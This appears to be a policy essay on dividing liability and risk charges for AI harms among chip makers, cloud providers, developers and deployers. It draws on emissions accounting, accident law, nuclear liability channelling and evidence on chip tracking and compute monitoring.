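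Gopalakrishnan and colleagues consider a regulator that doesn't know what it costs each firm to cut pollution. Their main result is that, among all rules whose shares add up, the Shapley value minimizes the worst possible departure from the best pollution level. To see why a balanced split might help, suppose a developer and a deployer jointly cause a risk, and each makes a fraction of the ideal effort equal to its share. With an 80–20 split, the company with the smaller share makes only a fifth of the ideal effort, even though it may be the one with the cheap safety measure. With equal shares, each makes half the ideal effort, whichever of them has that measure.

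That guarantee limits the damage but doesn't remove it, and the comparison leaves out rules that charge for more than the total. It also assumes that the chain has a leader, such as Walmart, that wants its suppliers to pollute less and pressures them to do so. That may not be true in AI. A large cloud provider might play that role for AI safety, but a small deployer that depends on one developer's model could not.

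Gopalakrishnan, in *Essays on sustainable operations management*, also examines the nucleolus, another way to divide a total. Roughly speaking, it sets the shares so that the strongest complaint from any group of companies is as weak as possible, then does the same for the next strongest. The setting is Canada, where the federal government has pledged since 2016 to consider upstream emissions when it assesses fossil fuel projects, according to *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains*. One option is to reject any project whose share exceeds a threshold.

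Double counting would be harmful there, because the same tonnes might cause several projects to fail. Gopalakrishnan reports that the nucleolus avoids this distortion and guarantees firms a minimum incentive to adopt cleaner technology. For the research assistant, where the four companies are equally necessary, the nucleolus also gives each company 2.5 units.

### A quarter of the risk and a quarter of the incentive

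The main criticism of all these rules follows from the economics of teams, where each member makes the right effort only if it bears the whole result. *Double counting in supply chain carbon footprinting* (Caro, Corbett and colleagues, 2013) reaches the same conclusion for carbon. In its model, any combination of firms can influence each process in a supply chain. Either a regulator taxes firms on the emissions allotted to them, or a leading company offsets the whole chain's emissions and recovers the cost from the others. In both cases, firms make the best effort only if the allotted emissions add up to more than the actual total, even if the tax equals the true cost of the damage.

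The developer's $3 million measure removes 5 of the 10 units, which is worth $5 million a year. With a quarter share, the developer saves only $1.25 million, so it doesn't take the measure. Under the value-added rule, if the regulator subtracts all 5 units from the developer's own entry, the developer saves even less, keeping 20% of the saving, or $1 million. The deployer saves $0.8 million and the laboratories $3.2 million, so most of the benefit goes to customers who can't make the model safer.

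Longer chains make this worse, since each of ten equal parties would have only a tenth of the incentive. The GHG Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* argues that accountability weakens as more parties answer for the same emissions. That criticism is aimed at scope 3, but the problem is worse for shares because each new party reduces everyone else's. A small official share could also reinforce a narrow sense of responsibility among engineers. Cen and colleagues describe interviews in which Widder and Nafus found that engineers who build one module of an AI system tend to take responsibility only for that module.

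Full charges are hard to justify to the companies that pay them. At $1 million per unit, the government would collect $40 million a year from the four companies for an expected harm of $10 million. The chip maker could ask why it should pay for the whole catastrophe when three other companies have also paid for all of it. An economist would answer that the charge is an incentive and doesn't measure blame. Lenzen and colleagues doubt that anyone can read such figures neutrally, because people inevitably take a footprint to mean that they bear some responsibility for it.

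Their trials support the objection less than one might expect. One organisation had already accepted full responsibility for its suppliers' greenhouse gas emissions and published targets. It worried that outsiders would distrust a method that suddenly cut its figure and shifted some of the blame. Lenzen and colleagues also mention campaigners who asked jewellery buyers to take responsibility for the safety of gold miners, and who might not want to tell those buyers that they were only partly responsible. These organisations were reporting figures, though, and none faced a bill for four times the damage.

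A regulator might try to satisfy both sides by leaving the shares at 2.5 units and raising the price to $4 million per unit. The developer's measure would then save it $5 million, enough for it to act. But each company would again be billed $10 million, for a total of $40 million. The chip maker would have the same complaint as before, because the charges still wouldn't add up even though the shares did.

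How reliably the shares are allocated also matters. Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang (2025), in *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, argue that regulators can discipline companies better by requiring them to allocate supply-chain emissions to individual firms, especially where the allocation is reliable. Nobody can yet allocate catastrophic risk reliably. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) offers a formal scheme that scores each party's responsibility for a harm along several dimensions and weights the scores, but it starts from a harm already observed.

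Without reliable shares, the split could start from a default that companies can argue against. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* takes this approach from Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. In its account, each contributing party is liable for its share and must produce evidence to dispute that share. For the research assistant, the default might be 2.5 units, and a chip maker that wanted less would have to open its records. This would bring out information that companies now keep confidential, but the companies with the best lawyers might end up with the smallest shares.

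Bargaining could restore some of the lost incentive. With equal shares, the developer's $3 million measure saves each of the four companies $1.25 million, or $5 million in total. The developer would lose $1.75 million by paying for the measure alone, but any two of the other companies could cover that loss out of their savings. Each of the three would prefer to let the other two pay.

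## The case for charging whoever controls the risk

A point-of-control charge starts from the safety measures each company could take, whereas full counts, single holders and split shares all start from the research assistant's 10 units of risk and assign them to companies. A regulator estimates how many units each measure would remove and charges the company for those units until it takes the measure. At $1 million per unit, a developer that could halve the risk owes $5 million a year until it does so, and nothing afterwards. A company with no useful measure to take owes nothing, even if the assistant couldn't run without its product.

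### The cheapest avoider

The economic argument for charging whoever controls the risk comes from the study of accident law. Lawyers have traditionally seen liability mainly as a way to compensate victims, as Faure explains in *Attribution of Liability* (2016), whereas economists see it mainly as a way to prevent accidents. Companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to avoid it. The best company to charge is then the one that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, known as the least-cost avoider.

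Suppose again that the developer can halve the research assistant's risk for $3 million a year and the deployer can halve it for $4 million. A regulator that charges only the developer for the 10 units of risk gets the cheaper measure, which charging each company in full doesn't guarantee.

A regulator that charged the deployer by mistake might still get the right result, because the deployer would rather pay the developer $3 million to act than spend $4 million itself. But the deployer would first have to find out that the developer had a cheaper measure, and a small deployer might struggle to get a large developer to negotiate.

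Liability often falls on someone with less control over the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI agent that makes an error because of the system that stores and retrieves its information. The human supervisor who approved the agent's last step may be liable instead of the system's designer.

### Knowing about the harm and being able to avoid it

Düvel and García-Portela make a moral argument that also supports charging whoever controls the risk. In their view, to be morally responsible for emissions, someone must have caused them, had an opportunity to know about the harm (the knowledge condition), and had a real possibility of avoiding it (the avoidance condition).

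Düvel and García-Portela argue that some companies lost the excuse of ignorance before 1990, since ExxonMobil had robust scientific information in the 1970s and 1980s. Many people date the end of that excuse to 1990 because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report that year. For the avoidance condition, Düvel and García-Portela distinguish luxury emissions, such as those from a cruise, from subsistence emissions. A poor household that has only a polluting fuel to cook with may know about the harm and still not be responsible for it.

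They use these conditions to defend consumption-based accounting, which assigns more emissions to rich countries. People in those countries tend to know more about climate change and can cut emissions with less hardship. The argument therefore depends on consumers being richer and better informed than producers.

The deployer is the closest match to the consumer in AI, but it is often the smaller and less expert company. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use them, while deployers know their own plans but may not know the model's weaknesses. The reasoning that favours consumption-based accounts for countries would therefore often support charging the developer in AI. It might still support charging the deployer when a large bank uses a start-up's model.

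Düvel and García-Portela say that, ideally, someone would check both conditions for every emission. Nobody could do this for whole countries, so they settle for a rule about consumption, but they acknowledge an account based on control as an alternative. Checking four companies is more manageable. In the research assistant's chain, the developer could discover the dangerous capability by testing its model, and the deployer could discover that a customer is not a biologist. The chip maker could do neither, so it has an excuse for everything except flaws in its own processors.

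A company can also cause another's ignorance. If a government removes global warming from the school curriculum, Düvel and García-Portela would assign the resulting emissions to the government, even though its citizens produced them. By the same logic, a developer that concealed a weakness in its model would take over the deployer's responsibility for failing to guard against it.

A developer couldn't avoid the charge by refusing to test, because the condition requires only an opportunity to know about the risk. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a legal version of this rule. If a developer's internal risk assessments or an AI system's logs identified a potential harm, the law would treat the developer as having known about it. If they didn't, the developer could call the harm unforeseeable only if reasonable inquiry would not have revealed it.

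*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites an argument by Fraser and Suzor that a party must have both knowledge and control at once to be accountable. Neither company has both if the developer knows about a weakness that only the deployer can guard against, and the deployer doesn't know about it. A point-of-control charge could address this by treating a warning as a safety measure, so that the developer would owe for the units a warning could have prevented.

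### Overlapping safeguards

Suppose the regulator has now assessed the whole chain. Acting alone, the developer could remove 6 of the assistant's 10 units of risk, the deployer 3, the cloud provider 2 and the chip maker 1. These invented figures add up to 12, which is more than the assistant's entire risk.

They exceed 10 because several measures might stop the same attack. If the developer removes dangerous knowledge from the model, the deployer's identity checks have less left to prevent. The developer's measure multiplies the risk by 0.4, the deployer's by 0.7, the cloud provider's by 0.8 and the chip maker's by 0.9. If the measures work independently and all four companies act, the remaining risk is

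10 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 2 units

Together, the companies can therefore remove about 8 units. For 4.6 of these, only one company has a measure that would work. Two or more companies could each remove the other 3.4, so the total of 12 includes them at least twice.

Charging for control therefore doesn't get rid of double counting, and here it wastes money. Suppose the developer's measure costs $3 million a year, the deployer's $2 million, the cloud provider's $1.5 million and the chip maker's $0.9 million. Each measure costs less than the charge it avoids, so all four companies act. They spend $7.4 million and leave $2 million of expected harm, for a total of $9.4 million. If only the developer acted, the total would be $7 million. None of the other measures would reduce the remaining $4 million of expected harm by enough to be worth its cost.

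One remedy is to rank the measures by cost per unit removed and charge each company only for the units its measure removes beyond those already removed by measures ranked above it. The developer comes first, at $0.5 million per unit, and owes for all 6 units. The deployer comes next and could remove 30% of the remaining 4 units, so it owes for 1.2. Another remedy is to divide each overlapping unit equally among the companies that could have removed it.

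| Company | Units it could remove alone | Units only it could remove | Charge if the cheapest measure comes first | Charge if companies share the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Deployer | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Cloud provider | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chip maker | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 12 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

With these costs, both remedies lead only the developer to act, which is the best outcome. But ranking requires the regulator to know what every measure costs, and companies have a reason to exaggerate those costs, since the chip maker would owe for 1 unit if its measure ranked first and only 0.2 if it ranked last. Sharing the overlap doesn't require cost figures, but it weakens the incentive to act, as split shares do. The developer would owe $4.4 million, so it wouldn't spend $5 million on a measure that prevented $6 million of expected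 harm.

Nobody owes anything for the last 2 units under either remedy, because nobody can remove them. If the companies in the chain had taken every available measure, they would pay nothing for the remaining harm, so they might run systems that weren't worth the risk. Cooter and Porat suggest a fixed tax on taking part, which would fill this gap. Düvel and García-Portela accept a similar gap for early emissions, since nobody is morally responsible for most of them, and would distribute any remaining costs by another principle, such as ability to pay.

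The charges also depend on which measures the regulator counts. If the regulator counted withdrawal from the chain, every company would owe for 10 units, just as under a full count. The distinction between luxury and subsistence emissions suggests that companies should answer only for harm they could avoid while still running a useful business. Turning away one suspicious customer would probably count, but leaving the market would not.

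### Nuclear channelling

A regulator could avoid all these calculations by choosing one company with a lot of control and excusing the rest. Nuclear law does this through channelling, which directs all liability for an accident to the plant's operator. If a faulty component causes a release of radiation, victims can't sue the component's manufacturer.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) explains why the 1960 convention, one of the main nuclear liability treaties, holds plant operators liable even if they were not at fault and requires them to carry insurance or other financial security. It does so because operators are in the best position to ensure the safety of their plants. Channelling liability to operators also spares victims long chains of lawsuits and countersuits, since they would otherwise have great difficulty establishing which of several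 companies was legally responsible.

Channelling liability to the operator also makes insurance simpler. Suppose insurers are willing to risk $20 billion in total on one plant. If the operator and three suppliers each need a policy, the insurers might provide $5 billion to each. If a court then found only one supplier responsible, just a quarter of the money would be available for compensation. With channelling, the insurers can use the whole $20 billion to cover the operator.

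The treaty generally bars an operator that has compensated victims from recovering the money from its suppliers. The Nuclear Energy Agency says that each supplier would otherwise have to insure itself against a risk that the operator's policy already covers. Several policies would then cover the same accident, and this double counting would make the industry pay several premiums with no additional benefit to victims.

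The main criticism of making only the operator of a nuclear plant liable is that suppliers have less reason to be careful, though Faure notes that regulation can give them another. Almost all legal regimes still hold only the operator liable, according to *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, whose subtitle raises the possibility of making nuclear architects and engineers liable too.

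A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that victims of a nuclear accident should still sue only the operator, but that the operator should be able to sue a negligent supplier (testimony on openparliament.ca). The witness cited Fukushima, saying that General Electric, the reactor's designer, had known of problems with its design and manufacture, and that these contributed to the radiation leaks although they did not cause the accident. Under the proposal, victims would keep the convenience of a single defendant, but suppliers would need insurance again.

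The Paris Convention already has two narrow exceptions. An operator can recover money from an individual who intentionally caused the damage, though not from that individual's employer, and from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it.

Contracts could restore some of the lost incentive in AI too. Suppose only the developer is liable and it has already taken its own measure, leaving 4 units. The deployer could still remove 1.2 of them through identity checks that cost $0.5 million. The developer could pay for the checks or refuse access to deployers that didn't carry them out. The developer would have less influence over a chip maker with plenty of other buyers.

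### Channelling liability to AI developers

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes applying the nuclear model to the developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers alone would be liable to outsiders for "critical AI occurrences", Trout's term for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, or whether they affect critical infrastructure. Developers would be liable up to a cap, even if they were not at fault, and would have to carry insurance.

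The case for charging developers relies on earlier economic research, which tends to find that they are the least-cost avoiders. Operators of AI systems can also reduce harm, but less so as the systems become more autonomous or developers come to know much more about them than operators do. Trout expects both conditions to hold for the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

The nuclear precedent gives less clear support for charging developers. It makes the company that runs the plant liable and excuses the company that designed the reactor, and an AI developer designs the model. In the research assistant's chain, the developer also runs the model in rented data centres, so it could count as both designer and operator. If the deployer downloaded the model and ran it on its own machines, the deployer would look more like the operator. Under nuclear law, a public authority designates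 each plant's operator in advance, and courts must accept the designation. An AI regulator would need a similar procedure.

Trout argues that a cap on liability is necessary to keep insurance affordable, but a cap can weaken the incentive to reduce risk as much as a split share does. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the cap is $20 billion, the developer would pay for at most a fifth of the harm. Removing 6 units would then save it $1.2 million a year in expected payments, so it wouldn't spend $3 million to remove them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, and points out that the American cap on nuclear liability limits what the industry pays but not the actual risk of harm.

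Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps what any company can pay, so a legal cap set well above that level, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase what developers have at stake. Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that it would only reduce how much they do.

Private insurers can't cover such sums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, which is a tenth of the $200 billion cap and a fifth of the cost of the example's catastrophe. Trout would have the government act as insurer of last resort for the rest and charge premiums based on risk. These premiums would in effect tax catastrophic risk, and to set them the government would have to estimate the same probabilities as a regulator that charged for units directly.

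The insurance requirement is also meant to improve safety. The developers that push ahead fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for a loss they consider unlikely. Insurers might also supervise developers, as they do nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. In a related scheme, a utility ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body, which then took them to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost their job.

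In the 2025 article, Trout, by then at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, no longer argues that developers are the least-cost avoiders. The article leaves that question open, though it reports a growing consensus among scholars that they are, subject to various caveats. It instead argues for channelling liability because of how it affects insurers. Liability insurers can reduce their losses either by preventing harm or by helping clients avoid blame, and cyber insurers have sometimes done the latter. Helping clients avoid blame saves insurers less if the law states clearly who must pay, regardless of fault.

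Trout prefers compulsory insurance that covers only a few major developers and only catastrophic risks, ideally through an insurer that the developers own together. If many developers and deployers instead had to insure against all sorts of harm, with limits of around $100 million, Trout expects insurers to spend little effort on each client and probably to exclude catastrophes wherever the rules allowed. The largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. This argument for channelling depends on what insurers can supervise, and it would hold even if some deployers had cheaper safety measures.

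In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) includes channelling among the nuclear liability principles that might be relevant to AI harms that cross borders, but doubts that rival governments would easily agree on a treaty. Tran's example is a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. The company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. If liability fell only on a developer that the victims' courts couldn't reach, the victims might get nothing.

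Under the Paris Convention, when nuclear material arrives from a country outside the treaty, the operator due to receive it is liable, so that victims always have someone to sue within the treaty's territory. An AI law could likewise make developers liable by default, and make deployers liable when they use a model whose developer is beyond the law's reach.

### Joint liability for developers and deployers

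*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes varying liability with the source of the problem. It distinguishes systems that a company deploys once from those it continually updates. It also distinguishes problems that arise independently of the companies and users, such as outdated data, from those that someone creates strategically, such as by feeding a system misleading data.

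| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System continually updated |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the companies and users | Developer | Developer |
| Strategic behaviour | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

One of their examples is a car park that reads number plates. If a country changes the design of its plates, the developer should provide an update. If drivers use fake plates, the car park's operator should deal with it. With a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and the operator both influence how well it resists manipulation, so both should be liable.

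The research assistant probably belongs with the chatbot, since its main danger is a user who deliberately gets around the safeguards. The developer would be responsible for a fault in the dosing app that arose because medical knowledge had changed. However, Kretschmer and colleagues were writing mainly about unlawful or harmful outputs that companies can correct, and their table doesn't cover capabilities that are dangerous from the start.

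They favor joint liability mainly because neither company can solve such problems alone. The deployer deals with users but may be unable to change the model, while the developer can't retrain its model after every complaint. Joint liability would encourage the two companies to work together. They also argue that developers should not be able to use contracts to pass the duty to correct unlawful results to deployers or users.

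They also warn against placing too much of the burden on developers, because large developers can bear legal risk more easily than small ones, and because developers might concentrate on applications for which someone else is liable. Trout's proposal is open to both objections, although compulsory insurance would spread some of the risk.

Joint liability would also prevent double counting in compensation. Under the usual rule, as Faure describes it, a victim can claim the full loss from any of the liable companies but cannot recover more than that in total. The company that pays can then recover part of the money from the others, according to each company's contribution and fault. Colorado's 2026 law instead allocates fault directly between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

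Joint liability has the same weakness as split shares because the payments add up to the actual harm. If the developer and the deployer each ended up paying half, the developer's 6-unit measure would save it $3 million, which is what the measure costs. But a $100 billion catastrophe would bankrupt most deployers. A developer large enough to survive would then pay for the whole harm, so the measure would save it the full $6 million. For catastrophes, joint liability might work much like channelling liability to the developer, except that a small deployer would also need insurance and could lose its business over a risk it barely controlled.

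The two proposals differ more over models that anyone can download. Trout's rule has no exception for them, so a developer that gave away an advanced model could remain liable for whatever others did with it. Kretschmer and colleagues would first hold liable the deployer that adapted the model. A point-of-control charge on the developer would have to apply before publication, while the developer can still test the model, remove dangerous knowledge or decide not to publish it. Once others have copies, the developer can no longer change them, so any later charge would fall on whoever adapted or ran the model.

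## What each party can see and stop

Nobody has measured how much of the research assistant's risk each company could remove. That depends on what each company can observe, what it can prevent, and what prevention costs. Most of the evidence concerns chip makers and cloud providers, because governments have tried to use both to control who gets large amounts of computing power.

### Chip makers

A chip maker knows which processors it sold and who bought them, and it can refuse to sell to a buyer. But the buyer may resell the processors or rent them out, and the chip maker usually can't see what the processors are running.

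US export rules long had a similar gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers them, concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the shipment limits this way.

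A seller now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 Nvidia H100 processors, a 2022 model. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later, even if its operator had no part in the original sale.

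The rule requires chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including finding out who owns them indirectly (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). However, the test concerns where a company is based, not what it plans to do, so an American group that wanted to build a weapon would pass it.

Screening also fails when a buyer lies or smuggles the chips onward, so Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where the chips are and may become part of the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the companies, and signals from the chips themselves as methods the Act would allow. With signals, a server in a known place contacts the chip and times its reply. Light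 travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

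*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a middle position. It finds that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that they would cost a "feasible but non-trivial" amount and have significant shortcomings. CSET favours signals backed by physical inspections, and wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, but Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that owners who expect an inspector can move the evidence first.

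Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI ("neoclouds") to use its software for verifying the identity and location of its processors. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It already covers more than 100,000 processors, but a single large data centre can hold tens of thousands.

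None of this would change the research assistant's 10 units. Its processors are in a data centre where they are supposed to be, and a location check can't show what they are doing. Location checks reduce a different risk, that someone trains a dangerous model on smuggled chips.

### Cloud providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. A provider would help secure its customers' models, keep records, verify customers' claims, and cut off those who broke the rules. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues thought a provider could see.

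| Information | What it can show | Do providers have it? | Can customers disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware rented and hours used | How much computing a job takes, and probably its type | Yes | Barely, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether a job is large-scale training | Yes | In part, probably by running more slowly |
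| Activity inside each processor | The same, in more detail | Some do | In part, probably by running more slowly |
| Code, data and settings | What the model is learning or doing | No | – |

For catastrophic risk, the missing information in the last row matters most. A provider can probably tell that a customer is training a very large model, but not whether the training data include research on pathogens.

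A provider's controls are similarly coarse. Heim and colleagues rated suspending a customer's account as highly feasible, since providers already do it, but found that a provider could not block one particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data. The research assistant's cloud provider could remove all 10 units by suspending the developer, but this would also shut down every other product that relied on the developer's models there. Suspension may be a good threat against a developer that breaks the law, but it is a poor response to one malicious biologist among thousands of honest ones.

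Governments have made little progress on identifying customers in the way Heim and colleagues hoped. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS*, 2024). Providers would also have reported foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, still described the rule as unfinished in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their case study. They had wanted to extend identification to domestic customers who used enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The November 2026 rule instead screens for customers with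 ties to particular countries.

Detection of large training runs has advanced further. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that software could recognise training accurately when customers cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguised their work. No published study had measured how often detection based on power consumption raised false alarms.

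Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) provided such figures from simulations. Training repeats the same steps, so a data centre's power use follows a regular pattern. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Given a full day, it detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise tested, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing power to reach the same result.

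Suppose the operators of 1,000 data centres say they only run finished models, but 10 of them are secretly training new ones with the best disguise. At the full-day rates, the method would catch about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag one honest operator. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, it would flag about 10 honest operators, so roughly half of all investigations would be wasted. Real data centres that run many customers' jobs at once may be harder to classify than simulated ones.

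A developer could also split a training run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a modest job. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that such runs are detectable, but notes that this depends on every provider recognising the part on its own machines. Someone would then have to combine the providers' findings. Heim and colleagues recommended common reporting standards for this purpose, which would require competing providers to give information about their customers to a shared system.

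Misuse of a finished model is even harder for a cloud provider to notice. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers monitoring for unusual amounts of computing. This might reveal someone using AI to search software for vulnerabilities, since longer searches find more, but even those searches may not stand out. A customer who asked the research assistant a few dozen questions about a pathogen would use no more computing power than any other biologist.

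The cloud provider would have to read the questions to catch that customer. The same paper describes automated monitoring of selected customers, with technical protections for their privacy, but expresses doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. It also cites an objection that identity checks conflict with privacy rules. Some laws already require cloud providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, which is a precedent for limited monitoring.

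Confidential computing might ease the conflict. It uses special hardware to hide code and data from the machine's operator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that customers could use it to prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest. A developer might prove, for example, that it had left a particular pathogen dataset out of training. But the cloud provider would still need someone with scientific expertise to decide which facts customers should have to prove.

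### Developers

The developer chose the training data, so it can find out what is in it without special hardware. It can test the model before anyone else uses it and train it to refuse dangerous requests. If it also runs the model, as it does for the research assistant, it can filter questions and answers, look for patterns of misuse, and withdraw a deployer's access.

These measures also reach further than other companies' measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that one model can enable cyberattacks, spread disinformation and speed up weapons development, so an improvement to the model may reduce many risks at once. The improvement also benefits every deployer that uses the model.

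Testing can miss rare failures, however. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that testers see no failure in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 10,000 attempts without a failure, the developer can therefore conclude only that the safeguard probably fails fewer than 3 times in 10,000. If malicious users then made 100,000 attempts in a year, as many as 30 might succeed. This estimate assumes that they try the same kinds of requests as the testers, but they have good reason to try others. The developer may also not know which capabilities to test for. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warned that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict because they emerge as AI systems grow.

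A second weakness is that someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the developer's filters or the deployer's identity checks. The developer and the cloud provider share the job of preventing theft. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider secures the building, the machines and the network, while the developer controls which of its employees and programs can reach the model. If both follow good practice, they can probably stop opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not government-backed hackers.

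Few risks divide neatly between two companies, and theft does so only if a thief who is blocked at one company doesn't try the other. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a thief gets in through the developer's systems and a 1% chance through the cloud provider's. The total is very nearly 2%. If thieves don't switch, each company can remove its own half, and a charge on control would add up correctly. But a determined thief who can't get past the developer will try the cloud provider instead. If that happens every time, better security at one company removes almost none of the risk until the other improves as well.

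A developer that delays a model for further tests, or restricts what it can do, may lose customers to a less careful rival, while most of the benefit goes to the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a reason not to rely on developers to act voluntarily, even though they have the most effective measures.

### Deployers

The deployer knows its customers and often sees the results of their work. It also chooses which data, tools and accounts the AI system can use. A bank that lets an AI agent read accounts but not make payments has blocked one route to harm, whatever the model is capable of. Deployers can also keep logs, require a person to approve important actions, suspend a customer, or switch the product off.

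These measures work well for the dosing app. Its maker can set a maximum dose, require a doctor's approval, and compare the app's advice with patients' outcomes. If patients start to fall ill, the maker can withdraw the app the same day. The fault harms people one after another, so an early shutdown prevents most of the deaths.

For the research assistant, the deployer would learn of a catastrophe too late. Once a customer has the instructions for a weapon, switching off the assistant doesn't take them back. The deployer's best measure is to check customers beforehand, which costs money and turns away some honest biologists. Someone whom it rejects can also try another company that sells access to the same model. If 100 deployers each have a 99% chance of rejecting a malicious customer, and their checks are independent, the chance that at least one lets the customer in is

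1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer that removed the dangerous knowledge would protect against all 100 at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that, for some of the most severe risks, deployers and users act too late or on too small a scale.

A company's control therefore depends on both its place in the chain and the danger involved. The table shows each company's most useful measure against each of three dangers.

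| Danger | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training on smuggled chips | Check locations | None, unless the chips are in its data centres | Refrain, as the offender | None |
| Misuse of the research assistant | Fix flaws in processors | Suspend the developer | Remove dangerous knowledge, filter answers | Check customers |
| Hidden fault in the dosing app | Fix flaws in processors | Few | Test and correct the model | Limit doses, require approval, switch off |

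A fixed ranking of the four companies would be wrong for at least one row, so a regulator that charged them according to their control would have to assess each type of danger separately.

### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is also the most systematic survey of opinion on who should address AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

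The study covered 24 risks, and participants answered only about those they knew about. For each risk, they rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The actors were developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised models, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies such as regulators, users, and other people affected by AI.

General-purpose developers received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and governance bodies did on most. People affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. Infrastructure providers' ratings were comparatively low, but according to the study, they, deployers and users have moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

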